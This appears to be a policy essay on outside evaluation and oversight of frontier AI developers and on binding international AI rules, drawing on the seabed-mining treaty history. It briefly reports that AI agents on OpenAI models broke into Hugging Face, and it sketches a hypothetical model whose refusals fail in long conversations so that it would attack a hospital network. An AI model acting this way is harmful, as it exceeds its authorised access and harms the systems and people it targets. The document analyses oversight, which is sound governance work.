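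Incident reports are of limited use without the records behind them. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A public lab that had to rely on OpenAI's written account might never have noticed the gaps.

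### Current findings from a lab that trails

Access to companies' models solves the part of the cover problem that comes from the public lab trailing the frontier. The lab's own best model may be two years old, but its researchers can study this month's models if a company gives them access.

With fewer than 50 full-time staff and no frontier model of its own, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The evidence included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes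 that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

Access may therefore increase a lab's safety spillover, but access alone doesn't require any company to act on what the lab finds. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed that threshold and what to do about it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company would publish its own analysis, along with new safety measures, in the following weeks. That was a reasonable response, but a company that disliked the finding could have ignored it.

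### Depending on the companies

Ho and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project", an international research centre similar to CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. It would bring together leading experts and a great deal of computing power to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would get its models through agreements with the leading developers. They doubt that those agreements would be easy to reach, since researchers might copy the weights, imitate the model from its outputs or learn how to rebuild it. Several of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so their doubt deserves some weight. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting the project's membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing how researchers use the models. Safety researchers could also hold posts at both the project and a company to keep up with frontier work.

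The Chatham House essay also predicts that a safety lab would depend on what the companies tell it, unless the law requires more. It contrasts this with aerospace, where companies have to share information to meet safety requirements. It adds that even a company that publishes its safety concerns does so some time after discovering them. Leading developers had promised selected researchers access to their models by 2024, but the essay questions how much such promises mean without regulation behind them.

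The promises became more specific in September 2026. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted them to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sources told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

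Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

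Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also planned an intermediate arrangement under which evaluators would see less than METR but could publish without approval. The consulting firm Accenture was its first embedded evaluator, through a specialist business called Faculty. The two companies announced the partnership before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report.

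OpenAI was still finalising contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe it fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees who fear dismissal will say less to an evaluator, however good the evaluator's contract is.

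UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The arrangement lacks the safeguards of bank supervision, where a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Bank examiners publish much less than METR does, but they don't need publicity to make a bank respond.

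### A flaw found two weeks before launch

Suppose that on 1 March a public lab finds a flaw in a company's new model. After a very long conversation, the model stops refusing harmful requests and will break into a hospital's network if asked. The company plans to release the model on 15 March, and a proper fix would take four weeks.

If access is voluntary, the lab was lucky to find the flaw this early. NPR was told that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio agreed on five working days to test OpenAI's Astra and got four, although under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. In the example, the lab tells the company about the flaw. The company may well postpone the launch, but it may instead block the particular conversations that the lab used and release the model on time. The lab's contract may forbid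 it to publish confidential details without consent, as one contract seen by Reuters does. If the lab publishes them anyway, the company doesn't have to give it access again. Customers may therefore learn only that an independent lab tested the model.

A legal duty to give access improves the lab's position considerably. The company has to hand over the model 20 working days before release, so the lab has been testing since mid-February. The lab can also demand the training records, which show that the company's safety training used only short conversations. It sends its findings to the government, and the company can't suppress them or exclude the lab next time. Hospitals and insurers may react to the findings, and a court may later ask why the company released a model it knew to be unsafe. But the company can still release the model on 15 March. The lab can't publish the exact method without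 helping attackers, and a vague warning is easier to dismiss.

If an authority has the power to halt releases, it repeats the lab's test and on 4 March forbids the release until the company has fixed the flaw. The repair is ready on 29 March. The lab spends a week checking it, and the model comes out on 5 April, three weeks late. The company should be able to appeal, because the lab could be wrong, but the authority doesn't have to be certain to order a halt. If the delay costs $200 million and an attack would do $5 billion of damage, a halt is worthwhile when it has more than a 4 per cent chance of preventing one. The order should also cover use by the company's own staff if the flaw could do harm there.

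The lab doesn't need this power itself if it must report serious findings to an authority that can act on them and that must answer before the launch date.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission comes closest to having both access and a power to halt, since it can test general-purpose models and order them off the EU market. It can test a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the AI Act when the provider's documents don't show whether it has complied. It can ask to query the model or for deeper technical access, including to its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

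The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. A public lab could offer its staff for this work and study current models without waiting for a new law. The EFAI would first have to show that its partner AMD, which sells chips to frontier developers, had no influence over the evaluators.

These powers suit an investigation better than continuous research. The Commission has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, which would be hard to do within the two weeks in the launch example. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. The Commission may also be unable to examine models that a company uses only internally, and such models provided METR's most important evidence.

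### Visits cited as approval

Access can make legitimacy cover more convincing. A company that has given a public lab access can say that independent scientists examined its systems, even if the company chose the systems and the questions. A minister can say the same about the whole industry, and both statements can mislead people even if they are true.

A company can easily quote the reassuring half of a mixed finding and leave out the rest. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

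Redactions make it harder to check either half. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they rested on hidden evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement on those points. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what had sped up the research would show competitors how to go faster. Publishing more would make the work easier to check, but it could also increase the danger that METR was investigating.

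Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. METR takes no payment from them, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing encourages a "cordial relationship". Some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. To their credit, METR and Redwood disclosed that they made some drafting and redaction decisions in the Hugging Face investigation partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Accenture has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic pays it for evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

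More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. They want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) agrees that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The company has also said that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

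Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify properly, so investigators should gather evidence as scientists do and let outsiders draw their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also expose an evaluator who was too friendly to a company, because other researchers could see how weak the investigation had been.

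A public lab could meet several of these conditions more easily than a non-profit, because its budget wouldn't depend on the companies and a statute could give it a right of entry. It could let a second team, uninvolved in the original work, read the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether that evidence supports the conclusions. With every assessment, the lab should also publish a standard notice of what it asked to see, what it received, how long it had and whether anyone could have stopped the release. If a company then cited the visit as approval, journalists could check that claim against the notice.

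Congress is considering another way to make evaluators more independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed "independent verification organisations" would test whether companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped to draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" results to keep their customers. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state register of AI auditors.

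### What voluntary access has achieved

Supporters of voluntary access can point to results that count against the claim that companies use evaluators only for show. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access later that year. The Hugging Face investigators also got more from OpenAI when they complained about missing data.

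Voluntary access can also start quickly. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's promise, whereas a new law would probably have taken more than a year. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. A law that requires companies to hand over documents can't make employees volunteer worries that the documents don't mention. If every conversation could lead to fines under that law, companies might send lawyers to the meetings.

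The main weakness of voluntary access is that it reveals most about the companies most willing to be examined. METR's findings on accelerating research cover only Anthropic, so they don't show whether its competitors are moving faster with weaker safeguards. A statute could set a minimum level of access for every frontier developer, covering tests before release, training records and serious incidents, and leave companies free to offer more. It should also protect employees who speak to evaluators and let an authority stop a model while a serious finding is unresolved.

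## Keeping the rules from being bargained away

Governments can announce a public lab together with a binding rule and then drop the rule to win the last few signatures. Deep-sea mining is a close precedent. In 1982 the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea created a public mining operator, called the Enterprise, and required private miners to help it in several ways. Twelve years later, before the Enterprise had begun work, a second agreement removed most of those requirements.

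### The Enterprise and its pairings

Lumps of rock called nodules cover parts of the deep seabed. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and many lie beyond any country's jurisdiction. The Convention declared the minerals there the common heritage of mankind and set up the International Seabed Authority to control mining. Developing countries feared that a few Western companies would take the best sites, while industrial countries wanted their companies to have access. As a compromise, the Convention let companies mine under contract and gave the Authority its own operator, the Enterprise, to mine for everyone's benefit.

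The Enterprise would have started years behind the companies, with no ships, equipment or experience. To make up for this, the text of the Convention, published by the United Nations, required a company to get a contract before it could explore or mine. A member state had to sponsor the company, the Authority's council had to approve a written plan, and inspectors could visit its installations. In return, the company got exclusive rights to its site and protection against losing them.

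Each applicant also had to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose which part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because applicants didn't know which part they would keep, they had a reason to divide the area evenly, and the Enterprise would have received good sites that applicants had paid to survey.

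The rule on technology was more controversial. If the Enterprise couldn't buy suitable equipment on the open market, a contractor had to let it use the contractor's own technology at a fair commercial price. If another firm owned the technology and wouldn't promise the same, the contractor couldn't use it on the international seabed. Every contract would include these terms until the Enterprise had been in commercial production for ten years.

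Finally, the Convention limited production for up to 25 years. The seabed mines' total annual nickel output could not exceed the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. Suppose demand was 1 million tonnes five years before mining began and grew by 3 per cent a year. The first year's limit would be about 180,000 tonnes, with 38,000 tonnes reserved for the Enterprise. The rest would be enough for three private mines producing the maximum of 46,500 tonnes each. The limit mainly protected developing countries that mined the same metals on land, but it also guaranteed the Enterprise a place in the market.

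Member states would pay for the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

### What the 1994 Agreement removed

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Convention in 1982 because of its seabed rules, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. By 1984 eight industrial countries had agreed not to license overlapping sites, which gave their companies an alternative to the Authority. Sixty states had ratified the Convention by November 1993, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. They would have to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise without help from most of the countries whose companies could mine.

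After four years of informal talks, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, in July 1994. Its preamble attributes the changes to a turn towards "market-oriented approaches" and the wish for every country to take part.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to mine | Contract with the Authority | Kept, but harder for the council to refuse |
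| Reserved sites | Authority keeps one of every two sites | Kept, but the company that surveyed a site gets first refusal on a joint venture there |
| Technology | Companies must share it on fair terms | Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Production | Limit based on demand for nickel | No limit |
| Funding | Members pay for the Enterprise's first mine | Members owe it nothing for mining |
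| Later changes to the system | Three quarters of members can bind all of them | Ordinary amendment procedure |

Permission became harder to refuse because the council must now approve any application its technical commission recommends, unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each voting group, oppose it. If the council does not act within a set period, normally 60 days, the application succeeds. The proposed CAISI framework has the same weakness.

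The bargain partly worked. Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined within three years. Developing countries had given up the technology, the production limit and the money partly to attract the United States. It signed the 1994 Agreement but has never joined, because the Senate has not approved the Agreement or the Convention.

These obligations resemble the candidate rules for AI. The production limit corresponds roughly to a compute limit, the technology rule to an access obligation and the contract to a licence. Only the contract survived largely intact, probably because mining companies wanted it. A miner needs an exclusive right to its site before a bank will lend it money, whereas a developer can train a model without one. Negotiators who want an AI licence to survive may therefore have to attach something valuable to it, such as easier access to chips and foreign markets.

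### The Enterprise in 2026

The Enterprise has never mined anything. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026), it is still part of the Authority's secretariat and consists of an interim director general and one research assistant. They follow metal prices, comment on draft regulations and look for a joint-venture partner. The partner would bring money and technology, and the Enterprise would contribute reserved sites.

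The 1994 Agreement requires the council to consider making the Enterprise independent when it approves anyone else's commercial mining or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. Neither had happened by May 2026. A joint venture must also follow "sound commercial principles", which neither treaty defines. Potential partners hesitate because the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining.

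The 1994 Agreement is not to blame for all of this, since no private company has mined the international seabed commercially either. Deposits on land were cheaper to work, and a fully funded Enterprise might have spent its members' money on a mine that lost even more. But the agreement did remove the Enterprise's means of catching up if the industry ever started.

### The American order and the licence that remained

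The licensing rule now faces its hardest test, an executive order that President Trump signed on 24 April 2025. The order tells officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. It relies on a 1980 American law that Congress passed as a temporary measure until a treaty took effect for the United States.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had announced a month earlier that its American subsidiary would apply under that law. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the applications cover many of the same areas in which the company's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. The legality of the American permits under international law is disputed, and as of July 2026 the United States had not decided on the applications. Applications made outside the Convention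 also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise.

The Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company was still complying with its contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in June 2026, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. Even if the Authority wins, it can end a contract only for serious, persistent and wilful violations or for defying a final ruling, and the company must first have a chance to use its legal remedies.

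Members have defended the Authority's exclusive right to regulate the seabed, but they disagree about how to use it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that 46 countries favour a moratorium or precautionary pause, while others are impatient to start mining. Many contractors are slowing their exploration and blame the lack of regulations. The United States has therefore offered a faster route to mining while the Authority's members are still writing their rules.

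An AI developer could likewise hold a licence through one subsidiary and train without one through another, unless the law covered the whole company. The threat of losing a market would be a stronger deterrent in AI than in mining, because customers know whose model they are using, while nickel is hard to trace once a refinery has mixed it with other nickel.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

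The most important difference is that seabed negotiators weakened the public operator and kept the licence, whereas the worry about AI is that governments will keep the public lab and drop the rule. In both cases, the countries with the strongest companies would remove whatever burdened those companies most. For miners that was the public competitor with a claim on their technology, while for AI developers it would be the rule, since a trailing lab hardly burdens them.

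People negotiating AI rules also have some advantages. The international seabed belongs to no country, so any rule there needs broad agreement to be legitimate. Frontier data centres are inside countries that can already regulate them, and laws in the United States and China alone would cover most of the frontier, so negotiators don't need to weaken an AI rule to get 170 countries to sign it.

However, seabed miners in 1994 had no commercial operations to protect, while AI companies have tens of billions of dollars in revenue. A country that refuses to join is also more dangerous in AI, because a catastrophe at an unlicensed data centre could affect every country that had followed the rules, whereas an unlicensed mine damages an ecosystem and takes minerals from everyone else. And seabed negotiators could take thirty years over their regulations because nobody was ready to mine.

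### Red lines first or an institution first

People who want an international response to AI disagree about which part to build first. One side wants governments to agree on red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and then create a body to verify compliance. Its supporters, including those who call a public lab a distraction, point out that negotiators could build on the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Political agreement on a limit would also give technical staff a clear task.

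Some of their precedents for putting rules first are better than others. The European Union agreed its AI Act before anyone had settled all the technical details. Countries adopted binding cuts to ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987 and then tightened them as scientific advice improved. But nuclear energy is a poor example, because the IAEA opened long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The other side would start with an institution because it could build trust and skill. Trust may matter less than this suggests, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites without first running a laboratory together. The argument from skill is stronger, because someone has to develop equipment that can detect whether a data centre is training a model or only running one, and an agreement alone won't produce it.

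Timing should matter a lot in this dispute. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks which developments could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at MIRI and uses its proposed ban on training above a compute ceiling as his model. He identifies fifteen ways such a ban could become harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

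| Chance of reversing it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Training methods that need less computing; new kinds of AI or large gains from longer reasoning; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; public dependence on AI; more countries with independent AI power |
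| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The nearly irreversible problems are all technical, while most of the reversible ones are political. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but it can't make researchers forget a more efficient training method. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because normal training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train may need only a handful to run.

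This favours putting rules first, since a research lab can't stop a company from training the model that nobody can verifiably delete. A treaty can't stop it quickly either. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of the previous year's level. The table uses the slowest of those rates to show how far that requirement would fall while countries ratified a treaty, counting only from the day it opened for signature.

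| Treaty | From signature to force | Fall in the computing needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1.3 years | 4 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1.7 years | 6 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4.3 years | 110 times |
| Convention on the Law of the Sea | 11.9 years | About 490,000 times |

The trend is unlikely to last twelve years, so the last figure is only an illustration. But even the fastest treaty in the table would leave a fixed compute ceiling four times looser than its drafters intended, without counting the years of negotiation. If a lab first spent two years developing tests and governments then took two years to agree and ratify a rule, the ceiling would be 81 times looser.

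Barnett gives no date for when the window will close, and says that nobody can currently identify a point of no return. He infers that governments should act early. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, but the same uncertainty could justify almost any measure at almost any time. He also acknowledges that his proposed infrastructure is less useful for rules that rely on liability or company reports. A licence tied to market access might still work after chips have spread too widely for a ban.

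His immediate recommendations largely don't depend on the dispute over order. He recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chipmaking machines in few countries, improve chip monitoring, require developers to report dangerous abilities and start talks between Washington and Beijing. National governments can do much of this now. None of it requires a lab that trains large models, although a safety lab could develop the monitoring equipment.

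The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to combine the two approaches. It both banned the weapons and created an inspection body. While countries were ratifying it, a preparatory commission trained inspectors, who were ready to start when the ban took effect in 1997. An AI treaty could do the same. Governments would sign the rule first, and a few dozen assessors would then gain experience before they had to enforce it.

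### Devices that tie the lab to the rule

The most obvious safeguard is to put the lab and the rule in one treaty, so that no country can join the lab and skip the rule. The Law of the Sea Convention worked this way and also forbade members from opting out of individual articles. But its parties could still agree to rewrite it, and they did. An AI treaty could discourage this by ending the lab's mandate automatically if members suspended the rule. Ministers who liked the lab would then have a reason to defend the rule. A dispute over licensing could also close a useful research centre, however, so the clause should allow safety work to continue under a national institute with a different name.

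Governments could also withhold most of the lab's money until the rule takes effect. The condition would have to specify whose participation counts. To take effect, the 1994 seabed agreement needed 40 states, including at least seven with early investments in seabed mining, and five of those had to be developed countries. For AI, the condition could be that participating countries account for a set share of frontier training. If any 40 countries were enough, the lab could receive its whole budget without the rule binding any frontier developer.

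Suppose a lab has a planned budget of €200 million a year. Members release €20 million at signature for preparation and the rest in proportion to the share of frontier training that the rule covers. At 25 per cent coverage the lab gets €65 million, and at 3 per cent about €25 million. This works well if the countries negotiating the treaty host the developers. It would work badly for the EFAI, whose seven founders can't make Congress pass a law. Withholding the money would deprive their own researchers of funding without putting pressure on American companies.

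The payment formula needs a published measure of coverage, which would be worth having anyway. It could be defined as

coverage = training compute that needed a licence ÷ all training compute used for frontier runs,

with both quantities counted over the previous year. Imagine that American companies account for 80 units of frontier computing, Chinese companies for 17 and European companies for 3. If the European governments license their own companies, coverage is 3 per cent. If the United States does the same, it rises to 83. (The numbers are invented.) A minister who announced a breakthrough would have to explain the 3 per cent.

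A government could inflate this figure by counting weak duties as coverage. Publishing separate figures for licensing, access obligations and compute limits would prevent that. Secret training runs are a bigger problem because they are missing from both quantities. The office that publishes the figure should therefore give a range and state how much computing it can't account for. It should not report to the lab's director, who would be under pressure to make the figure look good.

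To counter legitimacy cover directly, the treaty could say that hosting, funding or using the lab never counts as evidence that a state has met its duty to regulate developers. Courts and official reviewers could apply that rule, but it wouldn't stop ministers from making the claim in public, and a law that tried to would be a bad restriction on political speech. It would be more practical to require every official report about the lab to include the coverage figure. In the experiments on nudges, support for the stronger measure didn't fall among people who learned how little the softer one would achieve.

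### A trigger and how to evade it

An automatic trigger would activate a rule when something measurable happened, without another vote. The Enterprise's trigger was badly designed because it depended on events that others controlled, and even then the council would only have to consider the matter. The 1994 Agreement contains another trigger that favours miners. A country whose company wants to mine can give the council two years to finish its regulations. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application and can approve it provisionally. Nauru invoked this provision in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023 with the regulations unfinished, although no company had yet applied to mine. A deadline like this helps whichever side benefits when negotiators fail to agree.

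A trigger for AI could use the lab's lag. A clause might read as follows:

1. Every six months, the Verification Office shall publish the number of months by which the Laboratory's best system trails the best system of any developer. It shall count systems that developers use only internally.
2. If the lag exceeds twelve months in two consecutive reports, no developer in a member state may begin a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without written permission from the licensing authority. This requirement shall begin 60 days after the second report, without a further decision by any member state.
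3. If a developer withholds information that the Office needs to measure the lag, the Office shall record a lag of more than twelve months.
4. The requirement shall end only if two thirds of member states vote to end it.

Suppose the December report puts the lab 16 months behind, so another report above twelve months would activate the licence the following summer. The government that hosts the leading developer wants to prevent this, so in May it persuades the company to lend the lab a model that finished training in January. The June report then records a lag of about five months, and the count starts again. In July the company takes the model back. One loan a year is enough to keep the requirement from ever applying, and both the government and the company can describe the loan as generous cooperation with public science.

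The drafters could close this gap by counting only systems that the lab had trained itself or had been free to study throughout the previous year. The host government would then look for another gap. It might argue, for example, that the company's newest model was an unfinished experiment rather than a system. It could also fail to pass the national law that makes the clause enforceable against companies, so countries should have to pass that law before they join. Even then, a state can withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal after three months' notice, and the Law of the Sea Convention after a year. A long notice period gives other countries time to respond, but it won't stop a great power that is determined to leave.

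The lag is also an odd basis for regulation. A company doesn't become safe because a public lab has nearly caught up with it, and a government could satisfy the clause by paying its lab to race. A fixed date would be simpler and much harder to manipulate. The treaty could require licences from 1 January 2029 unless two thirds of members voted to postpone them. The requirement would then take effect even if negotiations stalled, so companies would lose the advantage they usually get from delay. A lag trigger might still be useful for introducing licences earlier.

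### The leaders' call and the G20 compact

The diplomacy of late 2026 had produced nothing this specific. On 21 September, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed, according to Hindustan Times (2026). The endorsers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa, as well as von der Leyen. The leaders asked companies to introduce mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

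The call also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI crosses defined thresholds of ability. This comes fairly close to negotiating rules and an institution together. But governments would still have to choose the thresholds, and if AI crossed one, the institution would bring governments together but have no power under the call to stop a developer.

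The call is not binding, and its "mandatory" tests would become mandatory only if countries passed laws requiring them. The leaders of Britain and France did not sign, nor did those of the United States and China, where the five large American developers and their Chinese competitors are based. Even if all 22 signatories turned every demand into law for their own companies, those laws would cover very little frontier training.

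By contrast, Britain's proposed G20 compact could reach nearly all frontier developers, because the United States and China are both G20 members. The group also includes 17 other countries, the European Union and the African Union. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips, are not members in their own right. The G20 has no power to make law, so a compact would bind its members politically but would not bind companies until national legislatures acted. The G20 also works by consensus, so the American government could demand weaker wording before agreeing.

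The global minimum tax shows how rules can be bargained away after countries agree to them. In 2021 the G20's leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinational companies, and dozens of countries then wrote it into law, which is good evidence that a political agreement can lead to binding rules. But the United States did not adopt the tax, and in June 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main charges. An AI compact could likewise end up with strict licensing in countries that host few frontier developers and an exemption for the country that hosts most of them.

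Britain could make that outcome less likely by asking for a deadline for each member to have a licensing law in force, and for an annual coverage figure for each country. The 22 leaders could also require a recognised licence to sell frontier models in their own countries, which doesn't depend on American consent. Von der Leyen can't do this for the European Union by signature, since the Parliament and member governments would have to pass the law, but the Commission could propose one.
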